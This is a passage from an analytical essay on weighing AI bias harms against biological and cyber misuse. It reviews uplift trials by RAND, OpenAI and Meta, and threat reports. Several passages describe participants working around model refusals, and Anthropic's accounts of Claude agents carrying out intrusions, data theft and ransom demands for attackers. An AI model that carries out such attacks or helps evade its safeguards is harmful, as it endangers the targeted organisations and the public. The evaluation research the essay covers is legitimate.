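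Fairness researchers had already argued for the opposite order. On 31 March, DAIR (2023), the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published a statement by the researchers who wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They were responding to an open letter in which more than 2,000 people had called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They objected that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the existing harms, including the exploitation of workers, "massive data theft", synthetic media that reproduce oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

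They were criticizing talk of "powerful digital minds", and the statement doesn't discuss biological weapons. The objection still applies in part to Amodei's testimony, since the worst of his medium-term risks was also a forecast. Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* drew a similar contrast that November, noting that the homemade bombs that worried Congress in the 1990s had already killed hundreds of people.

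The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned against the launch. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the agency's engineers estimated the risk at about 1 in 100. Price suggests that the acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten everyone should be no higher than for commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights.

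Price's principle is a good reason not to dismiss biological misuse, but it doesn't show that misuse should come first. A harm that is certain and affects millions of people can outrank a terrible one that is very unlikely. Fairness researchers could therefore accept the principle and still reject Amodei's ranking.

Price also argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do so much harm that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to dismiss it. Titus's statement complicates this for biology, because a false alarm could also lead to deaths. Unnecessary restrictions on AI might delay new medicines, hold back food production and weaken the response to a new disease. He called this a doomsday scenario that people rarely discuss. He gave no estimate of the deaths, so his side of the comparison also lacks a baseline.

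Another objection is that multiplying probabilities by outcomes lets a very unlikely outcome dominate if it is large enough. Philosophers call an extreme version Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring back a fortune tomorrow. You are almost certain he is lying, but by this calculation you should hand over the wallet if the promised fortune is large enough. Similarly, somebody who wanted to rank biological risk first could keep raising the imagined death toll until it outweighed any amount of discrimination.

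Price thinks Pascal's mugging is a reasonable worry in general but not relevant to AI, because the probabilities of disaster that people have put forward are "very far from tiny". But he is writing mostly about AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and he gives no probability for a biological attack by a novice. Pascal's mugging is a real difficulty for the argument if each attempt has a 1 in a million chance of success, but not if the chance is 1 in 1,000, which is not tiny. This disagreement, too, depends on the baseline.

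Researchers' opinions don't settle the order either. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey that asked 1,345 AI researchers about eleven possible scenarios. Among the respondents, 86 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned about the spread of false information, 79 per cent about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73 per cent about dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. More than 30 per cent were this concerned about each of the other scenarios, including bias that makes unjust situations worse. Respondents may have meant that a scenario was likely, severe, or both. They were also experts in AI, and may have known no more about biological weapons than other scientists.

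### Who gets to set the order

The DAIR statement also argued for giving a say to immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering the output of AI systems, artists whose work companies had taken, and gig workers struggling to pay their bills. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *Stochastic Parrots*, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

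The July hearing illustrates the problem. Its three witnesses were the head of an AI company and two professors of computer science. Senator Josh Hawley put the strain on workers who clean up chatbots' output into the record by submitting a newspaper article. Titus similarly complained that AI developers and biosecurity specialists dominated the debate on biology. He wanted Congress to hear from economists, ethicists, doctors and patients as well.

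The objection shows that the harm from bias may be undercounted, because people who seldom suffer from bias may underestimate it and those who do often can't detect it. It doesn't show that a pandemic is less serious than discrimination. The victims of a future pandemic can't testify, because nobody knows who they will be. A better process for ranking the risks would improve the estimates, but it might still rank biological misuse first.

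Critics have also pointed out that developers benefit from talk of dangerously powerful products. Price quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, which argued that such talk "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Quartz made a similar criticism of Amodei's 2026 essay, which appeared on the same day as an update to Claude. Quartz called the essay "a positioning statement" by someone asking society to restrain a technology that his own company was racing to sell.

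The charge about regulation doesn't fit the 2023 testimony well. Amodei asked Congress to require safety tests and said that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Such rules could still help Anthropic if smaller competitors found them harder to meet. Price argues that attacks on motives are mostly irrelevant unless they affect the credibility of the advice. Here they do, to some extent, because Anthropic had kept the details of its biology study private and Gryphon was working for the companies whose models it tested. Independent trials with published methods were the obvious remedy. The people who ran the classroom exercise did not work for a developer, but their evidence was too weak to substitute for such trials.

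Some people reject the choice between the two kinds of harm. Harris (2023) took this view in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech she gave on 1 November, the day before she attended a British summit on AI safety. She said that AI-enabled cyber attacks and biological weapons were profound threats that demanded action. She also described an elderly man who loses his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with fake explicit photographs, and a young father in prison because of biased facial recognition. "Is that not existential for him?" she asked about the first man. She wanted AI safety to cover the "full spectrum" of risk.

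Harris used "existential" in a different sense from people who worry about human extinction. Losing a health plan may ruin one person's life without threatening anyone else's. Still, her examples make it hard to treat present harms as minor, and she was right that a government can act on both kinds of harm at once. Some measures, such as examining training data properly, would serve both purposes. The DAIR statement asked companies to disclose what they train their models on, which would help outsiders look for prejudiced text. Soice and colleagues wanted developers to remove the most dangerous scientific papers from the training data. Their preliminary estimate was that this would mean removing less than 1 per cent of the papers in a large biomedical database.

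Other measures, such as screening synthetic DNA orders to help prevent a pandemic or auditing hiring software for bias, address only one kind of risk. Price also wants both kinds to receive attention, but accepts that limited time and money force people to make choices.

### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Besides making a moral argument, many critics of catastrophic warnings make the factual claim that these warnings distract people from harms that are already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in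 advance, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter.

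The catastrophic headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, participants who had read them rated AI's capability to cause immediate harm 0.18 points higher than the control group did. The increase in the third experiment was smaller and not significant after correction for multiple tests.

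One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, participants who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction this narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The third experiment tested this again with more people and found no significant effect, with an estimate slightly above zero. Participants in every group of that experiment thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought immediate harms more likely. Together, the experiments are fairly good evidence against a large, general distraction effect on public opinion, at least from a single set of headlines.

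Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", and the experiments show that people's attitudes don't have to be. Participants rated the risks separately, so they could worry more about one without worrying less about the other. A fixed budget does force a choice, because money spent on biology can't also pay for an audit of hiring software. The participants were also members of the public, while developers, legislators and funders decide how to spend the money. Months of lobbying and private briefings might influence those decision-makers in ways that five headlines would not.

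Public opinion may not explain why biology moved up developers' lists. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, report that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement. They also report that concern rises more when people hear about harms closer to their own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. If so, a politician seeking votes would have had little reason to put engineered pandemics first.

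Spending records would be better evidence of crowding out than attitudes. In the speech where she warned about biological weapons, Harris also announced that ten philanthropies had made an initial commitment of $200 million to work that included protecting workers' rights and preventing discrimination. Funders therefore committed new money to present harms in the same year as the warnings, though nobody knows how much they would have committed without them. To find out whether developers moved staff from bias to biology, researchers would need each company's staff numbers on both problems before and after 2023.

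## Late 2023 to 2024: the first controlled trials in biology find little uplift

In January 2024, researchers published two trials that made the comparison Titus had asked for. In both, some participants had a language model as well as the internet, and others had the internet alone. Neither team reported a statistically significant benefit from the model. Participants made plans but did no laboratory work. The models dated from 2023 and developers have replaced them several times since, so the results can't show what current models do.

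### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the RAND trial that Casagrande had called preliminary. In the trial, 45 researchers played attackers in 15 teams of three. Casagrande's firm, Gryphon Scientific, helped design it and supplied 18 of the participants.

Twelve of the teams made up the main comparison. RAND wrote four scenarios, each describing a fictional group with particular aims and resources, and gave each scenario to three teams. One team had only the internet, and the other two each also had one of two language models from summer 2023, which RAND identified only as A and B. RAND decided at random which team got what. It suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

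Each team had seven weeks to write an attack plan, with up to 80 hours of work per member. RAND barred the teams from using printed books and the dark web, so the baseline was a little weaker than a real attacker's would be. If this had any effect, it should have made the models look more useful.

Eight experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Four judged whether the biology would work and four judged the rest of the operation. They scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then gave final scores. RAND combined the two kinds of score as follows:

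viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

A plan that scores 3 on both gets a viability of 3.0. A plan that scores 5 on one and 1 on the other has the same simple average but gets only 2.2, because an attack would need both parts to work.

| Viability score | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| Scenario 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
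| Scenario 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| Scenario 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a model averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time. Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5 per cent. No plan reached 7, the lowest score that RAND counted as satisfactory.

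Refusals may have lowered the scores. Model A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the internet. It might have helped them more without its safeguards. Refusals are a less convincing explanation for model B, which answered more readily but was slow and needed a lot of checking. One team reported that it had got the information it needed from model B but then produced the worst of the 12 plans, which suggests that users' impressions are a poor guide to uplift.

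The remaining three teams all worked on Scenario 3 with a model. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with language models, including at getting past their safeguards, but had no background in biology or operations. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of all. Mouton and colleagues attributed this to diligent reading of scientific papers, since the team had hardly relied on the model for the main parts of its plan. However, only four experts scored that plan, and they did not hold the joint meeting that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

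Mouton and colleagues concluded that the make-up of a team mattered more than whether it had a model. This also weakens the trial, because with so few teams, differences between people could easily hide the effect of a model. RAND also did not run an internet-only team of inexperienced people, so the trial could not measure how much a model helps novices, the people Amodei worried about most.

### What a p-value of 0.64 leaves open

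A p-value of 0.64 does not mean that there is a 64 per cent chance the models were useless. A confidence interval is more informative. The published scores imply a standard error of about 0.46 points, which is a measure of how much the difference would vary if RAND repeated the trial with new teams. With so few teams, the 95 per cent interval extends about 2.2 standard errors in each direction:

−0.22 ± 1.03, or from about −1.25 to +0.80

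The scores are therefore compatible with models making plans much worse or improving them by 0.80 points, nearly a quarter of the baseline score. "No significant difference" means only that the interval includes zero. To rule out a worrying improvement, RAND would have needed an interval so narrow that even an improvement at its upper end would be harmless.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, but a true gain of that size would have reached significance only about half the time. They estimated that detecting a difference as small as 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large.

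Even a gain of 0.80 points, the upper end of the interval, would have brought the average plan only to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale still means a plan with several flaws. This is fairly good evidence that the models of summer 2023, with their safeguards on, did not make such a team's typical plan workable. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model might occasionally help somebody produce an exceptionally good plan, and one such plan could matter more than the average.

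RAND's report concludes that planning a biological attack lay beyond the "capability frontier" of the models. The data better support its more cautious conclusion that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, objected to RAND's claim that language models did not increase the risk of an attack, because the exercise had tested only planning.

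### OpenAI's test of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, in which 100 people worked individually. Fifty had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and the other 50 were student-level participants who had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use only the internet and 25 to use both the internet and GPT-4.

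Gryphon wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would learn a complete route to a weapon. Participants had up to five hours and typically took about three.

Experts who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10 on accuracy (whether they included the key steps), completeness (whether they included the details needed to carry out those steps), and originality. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

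Participants with doctorates who used GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 higher on completeness than those without it. Among students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. GPT-4 had no clear effect on the other three measures. OpenAI described the result as "at most a mild uplift".

The gap between the experts' gain of 0.88 and the students' 0.25 could reflect expertise, refusals or both, because the two groups used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. The students had the ordinary version, and some spent a good deal of time trying to get past its safeguards. A simple text search found refusals in about 10 per cent of the students' conversations and 1 per cent of the experts'. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had expected, with a median age of 25, so they were not a good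 stand-in for novices.

OpenAI acknowledged that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the length of the answers, because language models write long ones and people searching the internet don't always write down every detail they find. The scores could also have hidden real help with later steps. A participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps in that part of the task, and Walsh pointed out that somebody who made one early mistake could therefore score about the same as somebody who knew nothing.

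### The dispute over multiple comparisons

OpenAI used one-sided t-tests to decide whether the gains were statistically significant. A t-test compares the gap between two averages with the spread of individual scores, and a one-sided test checks for a change in only one direction, here a higher score with GPT-4. OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and group of participants.

Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a model has no effect and researchers run ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they have a 40 per cent chance of at least one "significant" result. OpenAI therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Testing accuracy on five tasks in two groups takes ten tests, which would lower the threshold to 0.005. Counting all five measures gives 50 tests and a threshold of 0.001. None of OpenAI's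 results was significant after the correction. But OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the footnote should have been the main result. He said the correction is meant for researchers who search through many unrelated comparisons without a clear hypothesis. He argued that OpenAI had one obvious question, whether a language model makes people more accurate, so it needed only one test.

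He was right that the correction was severe for this purpose. An effect that a single uncorrected test would detect four times in five would pass a threshold of 0.005 less than half the time. OpenAI wanted an early warning, and it acknowledged that missing a real danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. However, a single test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate only if researchers choose it before they see the results. Total accuracy was a natural choice, but researchers could also have defended completeness, or the number of people who scored at least 8 out of 10, the score OpenAI treated as a level of concern.

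Marcus's other statistical arguments are less convincing. He noted that more experts reached a score of 8 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all landing heads, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so if chance had put slightly more capable people in the GPT-4 group, all five results would have shifted in that group's favor.

He also pointed out that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached that level on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still occur about one time in six. He also chose this task after seeing the results, which is what the correction guards against.

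The trial is best read as suggestive evidence that a version of GPT-4 without refusals helped experts write somewhat more accurate answers. Its result is also compatible with RAND's. The two trials used different scales, but a gain of 0.88 is close to the upper end of RAND's interval, and RAND's teams faced refusals. Neither side of the statistical dispute could say whether a gain of that size was dangerous. OpenAI wrote that it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and that participants had found dangerous material online more easily than it expected. Marcus wanted a larger trial of experts with a single test registered in advance.

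### Marginal risk, step by step

A month after the two trials, Kapoor and colleagues published their six-step framework for marginal risk. RAND's report contains enough detail for readers to apply the framework to its trial, though Kapoor and colleagues did not do so.

| Step | What an analyst should establish | What RAND's report provides |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The kind of misuse, the attacker and the attacker's resources | Four scenarios that specify all of these |
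| Existing risk | How serious the threat is without the model | Scores for four internet-only teams and a count of past attacks |
| Existing defences | What already prevents or limits the harm | A remark that attackers must avoid the police and have limited means |
| Evidence of added risk | What the model adds to existing tools | A difference of −0.22 points, with a wide interval |
| Ease of defence | Whether new or improved defences could offset the added risk | Very little, beyond a comparison of how readily the two models refused |
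| Uncertainty and assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | A small sample, planning only, and models that would soon improve |

RAND did best on the threat. For existing risk, it cited a terrorism database with 36 biological attacks among 209,706 over 50 years, or about one in 5,800. Those 36 attacks killed nine people in total. This record shows that small groups have seldom used biological weapons and have mostly failed when they did. It can't show how likely a much larger attack is, because the database contains nothing comparable.

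The largest gap is that researchers didn't check which existing defences would stop each of the 12 plans, or whether the plans written with a model were more likely to avoid them. A plan may look feasible and still fail because a supplier refuses an order or a neighbour calls the police. If every plan failed at the same defence, better-written plans would add little risk, and governments would know which defence to protect.

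The fourth step raises a different problem, because Kapoor and colleagues were concerned with open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards, and RAND tested no model without them. OpenAI's research version of GPT-4 comes closer to a model with its safeguards removed, and the people who used it had the larger gains.

The standard Kapoor and colleagues applied to earlier claims of increased risk also applies to RAND's trial, which found no increase. The trial has a well-described threat but only one imprecise comparison, which is not enough to show that the marginal risk was low. Even a complete analysis would not settle whether a developer should release a model because, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged, their framework doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks or cover threats nobody has thought of.

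### A sceptical review of the evidence

By late 2024, researchers had enough studies to review the field. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked whether the evidence justified the attention and money going to biological risk. The paper appeared in 2025 at FAccT, the fairness conference that had accepted *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* four years earlier. It examined two threat models, which are accounts of how a certain kind of attacker could use a given technology to do harm.

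Peppin and colleagues found four exercises with human participants that were relevant to the risk of a language model helping an attacker find information and plan. These were the RAND and OpenAI trials, a test that Anthropic had reported for its Claude 3 models, and the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had no internet-only group. Anthropic described a "minor uplift" but did not report the number of participants or the full statistics. Gryphon was involved in all but the classroom exercise, and Casagrande co-wrote OpenAI's study, so the four exercises were less independent than they might seem.

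Walsh had explained that independence was hard to achieve because a company that pays for a study of its own model has a conflict of interest, while outside researchers usually can't get versions such as the one OpenAI gave its experts. The trials were also expensive. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour.

Peppin and colleagues were most concerned with the steps after an attacker has the information, such as obtaining materials, doing the laboratory work or releasing an agent. They knew of no experiment linking access to a language model with success at these steps. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world had the necessary skills and access to materials. If that is roughly right, a model that improves a written plan may be little help to everyone else.

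In the second threat model, an attacker uses the biological design tools that Sandbrink had distinguished from chatbots. Peppin and colleagues found no known case of anyone using such a tool to cause harm, and little research on whether designs made on a computer would work in a laboratory. Even AlphaFold, a celebrated program that predicts the shapes of proteins, produced structures that were less useful for some drug-design calculations than those measured by experiment. Peppin and colleagues also expected the tools to improve unevenly, because biological data are expensive to produce and often private.

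Drug design is only indirect evidence about weapons, but if well-funded companies had trouble turning predictions into medicines, an attacker would probably have had trouble turning predictions into weapons. Peppin and colleagues thought the risk from design tools came mainly from states and highly skilled users.

Peppin and colleagues recommended that researchers study the whole chain from an idea to a release instead of testing only what a model knows. They also recommended concentrating on models built or trained for biology and giving less attention to general-purpose models. They wanted governments to support more precise threat models and realistic, well-controlled experiments before relying on tests or making them compulsory. For design tools, they also wanted comparisons with existing software, and tests on problems that scientists solved only after the tool's training data ended.

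These are sensible requests, and the missing link to laboratory work was a serious gap. But Peppin and colleagues also conclude that the language models of the time did not "meaningfully increase" the risk of an attack compared with the internet. That claim is stronger than the trials support, as the RAND interval illustrates. It would have been safer to conclude that nobody had shown an increase. They also wrote that every study with an internet comparison had found a non-significant increase, although RAND had measured a slight decrease and the paper's own table listed the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear.

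Developers were earlier suspected of gaining from talk of danger, but they may also gain from playing it down. Several people who wrote this paper worked at Cohere and Mistral, which develop general-purpose language models and might have to pay for any compulsory tests. Their argument should still be judged on its evidence, and the paper says it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI increases biological risk. It calls such harm "a future risk rather than an immediate threat".

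Critics of Amodei's ranking can reasonably cite the review to argue that governments were acting on thin evidence. But Peppin and colleagues did not compare biological risk with any other harm, so the review does not support putting bias first.

### The reply that models were improving

People who were still worried could accept the results and reply that the trials had tested early models. When the trials came out, GPT-4 was ten months old and RAND's models were about half a year old. Amodei's forecast was about the models of 2025 or 2026, so a null result for earlier models did not contradict it.

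Peppin and colleagues described a newer model, o1, which OpenAI reported could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. OpenAI still considered the risk limited, because non-experts would need practical laboratory skills that the model could not replace. Researchers had also begun to look at those skills. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory had been assessing since July how GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks.

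Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" level of biological risk in the company's own classification. This was a forecast, and no trial had yet measured the uplift from those models. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* argued that it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards were sufficient.

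Peppin and colleagues wanted better evidence before governments imposed requirements, while OpenAI was prepared to act on a forecast. The pace of development makes it hard to satisfy both. A careful trial takes months to design, run and score, and developers may release a better model in that time, so a null result goes out of date quickly. A positive result would last longer, because a more capable successor would probably help at least as much unless its developer added safeguards.

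## 2023 to 2025: cyber offence, from weak assistance to a reported espionage campaign

The biology trials stopped at written plans because nobody can safely let volunteers attempt a biological attack. Cyber offence is easier to test. Researchers can set up a practice computer that runs real software with known weaknesses, ask volunteers to break in, and see who succeeds, whereas RAND needed experts to judge how feasible a plan looked. But a practice computer has no security staff watching for intruders, so a real attack is harder than the exercise.

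Real cyberattacks are also common enough to study. In a post about attackers' use of AI, Microsoft (2024) reported tracking more than 300 hostile groups, including 160 linked to states and 50 that used ransomware, malicious software that usually locks a victim's files until the victim pays. By comparison, RAND's database contained 36 biological attacks in 50 years.

Attackers without a language model start from a higher baseline in cyber offence than in biology. Security professionals publish free tools for testing networks, and criminals sell ready-made attack tools to people who could not write their own. A fair test therefore has to measure what a model adds to these tools as well as to a search engine.

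Defenders can use the same models as attackers. If a model finds a weakness in a hospital's software, a thief could use it to get in, or the hospital could fix it first. Even if models help attackers a lot, networks may not have become less safe, because defenders might have gained as much.

### Meta's trial with 62 employees

Meta ran an early human trial of this kind on Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model it released in July 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) describes how 62 Meta employees tried to break into practice computers. Half had experience in offensive security, for example as people whom companies pay to attack their own systems. The other half counted as novices, but they had technical backgrounds and already knew how to control a computer by typing commands, which Meta required.

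Each participant spent an hour attacking one computer using a search engine and standard hacking tools. They then spent an hour attacking a different computer using the same tools plus a version of Llama without safeguards. Each attack had four phases: working out what the target was running, finding a weakness, getting in, and taking full control. Participants timed themselves, and a reviewer corrected their reports against records of the commands they had typed.

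| | Phases completed with the model | Average time per phase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 22% more (39, up from 32) | 9 min 12 s less | 0.34 |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s less | 0.75 |

The time comparison includes only people who reached the same phase in both hours. The p-values come from a test of how quickly participants completed phases, and neither result is close to statistically significant. No novice took full control of a computer, with or without the model.

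Wan and colleagues concluded that any benefit to novices was "marginal and inconsistent", but acknowledged that the trial could detect only large effects. The 31 novices could together complete at most 124 phases in each hour. If the phases were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from about 20 per cent fewer phases with the model to about 80 per cent more. This interval is only rough, because the same people took part in both hours and had to finish each phase before starting the next. Still, the data do not rule out a substantial benefit.

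The order of the two hours is a more serious problem. Meta randomised the order of the computers, but everyone used the model in the second hour. Participants might have done better then because they had practised, or worse because they were tired or late for a meeting. Meta could have controlled for practice and tiredness by giving half the participants the model in the first hour. One participant also worked more slowly because they let the model finish its long answers so that the observers would have complete records.

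Participants' opinions are a poor guide to how much the model helped them. Of the 31 novices, 22 said they had learned faster or more efficiently with the model, as did 17 of the 31 experts. But the people who felt the model had helped them most had saved hardly more time than the others. RAND found a similar mismatch when a team satisfied with its model produced the worst plan.

Wan and colleagues also tested whether Llama models could attack a practice network autonomously. In 85 runs, the models identified what was running on the target, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. Meta judged the risk of successful autonomous attacks to be low, but it had used a simple set-up and acknowledged that skilled users might get better results from the models. Meta also had an interest in a reassuring result, because it was testing a product it intended to give away.

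Results from the same year depended heavily on the task. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* had participants take over computers step by step. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) used self-contained security puzzles from a hacking competition. Working automatically, GPT-4 outscored 88.5 per cent of the human entrants, though doing well at separate puzzles did not mean that a model could carry out a whole attack. The study concluded that language models were not ready to replace human experts, and found that feedback from a person greatly reduced the models' failures.

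### What companies and the British government reported

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that five state-linked hacking groups had used OpenAI's models, two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. OpenAI closed their accounts. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024), the groups had mostly looked up public information, translated text, corrected code and done basic programming. The North Korean group searched for defence experts and drafted text it could use in deceptive emails. The Russian group, which Microsoft linked to military intelligence, asked about satellites and radar.

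OpenAI said this was consistent with its earlier tests, in which GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools without AI could do. Microsoft had found no significant attacks that used the models it monitored closely, and described AI as "another productivity tool" for attackers.

These reports are better evidence of how attackers behaved than a trial with volunteers, but the companies could see only what happened on their own services. State-linked groups also employ skilled people, who gain the least from basic help. A year later, the cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) included an apparent surveillance operation and the writing of anti-American articles in Spanish, which are different kinds of misuse from breaking into computers.

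In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that also had access to classified intelligence, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (NCSC, 2024). The report forecast how much AI would help different attackers over the next two years, on a rising scale of minimal uplift, moderate uplift, "uplift" and significant uplift.

| | Highly capable states | Other capable states and organised criminals | Less-skilled criminals and activists |
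|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceptive messages and password theft | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Malicious programs | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |

The table lists analysts' judgements, which can't confirm or refute Meta's result. The NCSC expected AI to help less-skilled attackers most with writing deceptive messages, which Meta's human trial didn't cover. It also expected capable criminals to sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay, which might let a novice benefit from a model without learning to use one.

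The NCSC updated its forecast in May 2025 with *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (NCSC, 2025). It expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks by improving existing methods, and thought entirely new ones less likely. It considered fully automated advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and expected skilled people to stay involved. It also warned of a widening gap between organisations that kept up with AI-assisted attackers and a large number that did not. The time attackers took to exploit a newly announced software flaw had already shrunk to days, and the NCSC was almost certain that AI would shorten it further.

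### An extortion campaign against 17 organisations

By the summer of 2025, attackers were using models as agents as well as advisers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's Claude models write and run programs on a user's computer. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it, potentially affecting at least 17 organisations in one month, including government, health care, emergency services and religious organisations.

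Claude was involved in every stage of the campaign. It helped find vulnerable organisations and break into them, sorted the stolen data, drafted ransom notes tailored to the victims, and used their financial records to suggest how much to demand. The demands were generally between $75,000 and $500,000 in cryptocurrency. If all 17 organisations had paid a demand in that range, the total would have been between about $1.3 million and $8.5 million. Anthropic did not say how much anyone paid.

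Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told The Verge that one person could now do what might once have required a skilled team. OODA Loop, which quotes the interview, also reports his comment that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that in this case people had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". The two statements give quite different impressions of how autonomous the model was, though both could be true if it carried out every stage under a person's direction.

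The case is weak evidence of uplift for novices, because the criminal gave Claude instructions about preferred methods, which suggests some existing skill. In the same document, Anthropic reported that people with few technical skills had used AI to develop ransomware, which it said would once have taken years of training. It also described North Korean workers who had fraudulently obtained jobs at technology companies and seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without AI. If these accounts are right, some people gained much more from models in 2025 than the novices Meta tested had a year earlier, but none of the cases had a comparison group.

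### The campaign Anthropic called GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign by attackers it labelled GTG-1002. It assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. The attackers targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins. It banned the attackers' accounts and notified the authorities, then published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) in November.

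Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, which included examining networks, finding weaknesses, breaking in and sorting stolen data. The attackers had built software that divided the campaign into tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies made several requests per second at the busiest times. Anthropic first reported thousands per second, then corrected the figure the next day.

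People chose the targets and built the system. They also decided when to move from examining a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take. Anthropic's shorter summary estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example from the full report, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. In another, Claude worked for two to six hours and the person for five to twenty minutes.

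The need for human approval may therefore have done little to limit the campaign. Even six decisions of twenty minutes each would take only two hours, so one person could have supervised several attacks in a working day. The campaign was still not a fully automated attack under the NCSC's definition, and it did not disprove the NCSC's May forecast. By 2026, models were completing simulated network attacks, which cast further doubt on the forecast.

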